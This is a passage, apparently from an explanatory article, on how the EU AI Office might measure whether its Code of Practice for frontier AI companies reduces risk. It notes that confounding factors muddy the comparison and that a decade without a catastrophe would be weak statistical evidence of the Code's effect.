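A study of real companies would take longer. The AI Office could track how many staff work on each risk, which tests they run, how often the results delay a release, and how well the safeguards withstand attack. It could compare these figures before and after a company began to follow the Code. Other changes would make the comparison harder to interpret, including a Californian law that also requires safety frameworks and the rapid improvement of the models. Reported incidents might also rise because companies now have to report them.

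Counting catastrophes would reveal little about whether the Code works. Suppose the Code halved the annual chance of a catastrophic attack from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without an attack would be about 90% with the Code and 82% without it, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the Code had worked. Researchers would have to use intermediate results, such as whether safeguards stop skilled attackers in tests, but the link between those results and real harm is also uncertain. In a November 2025 update to the Report, Bengio wrote that it is often unclear how effective current measures are at preventing harm.
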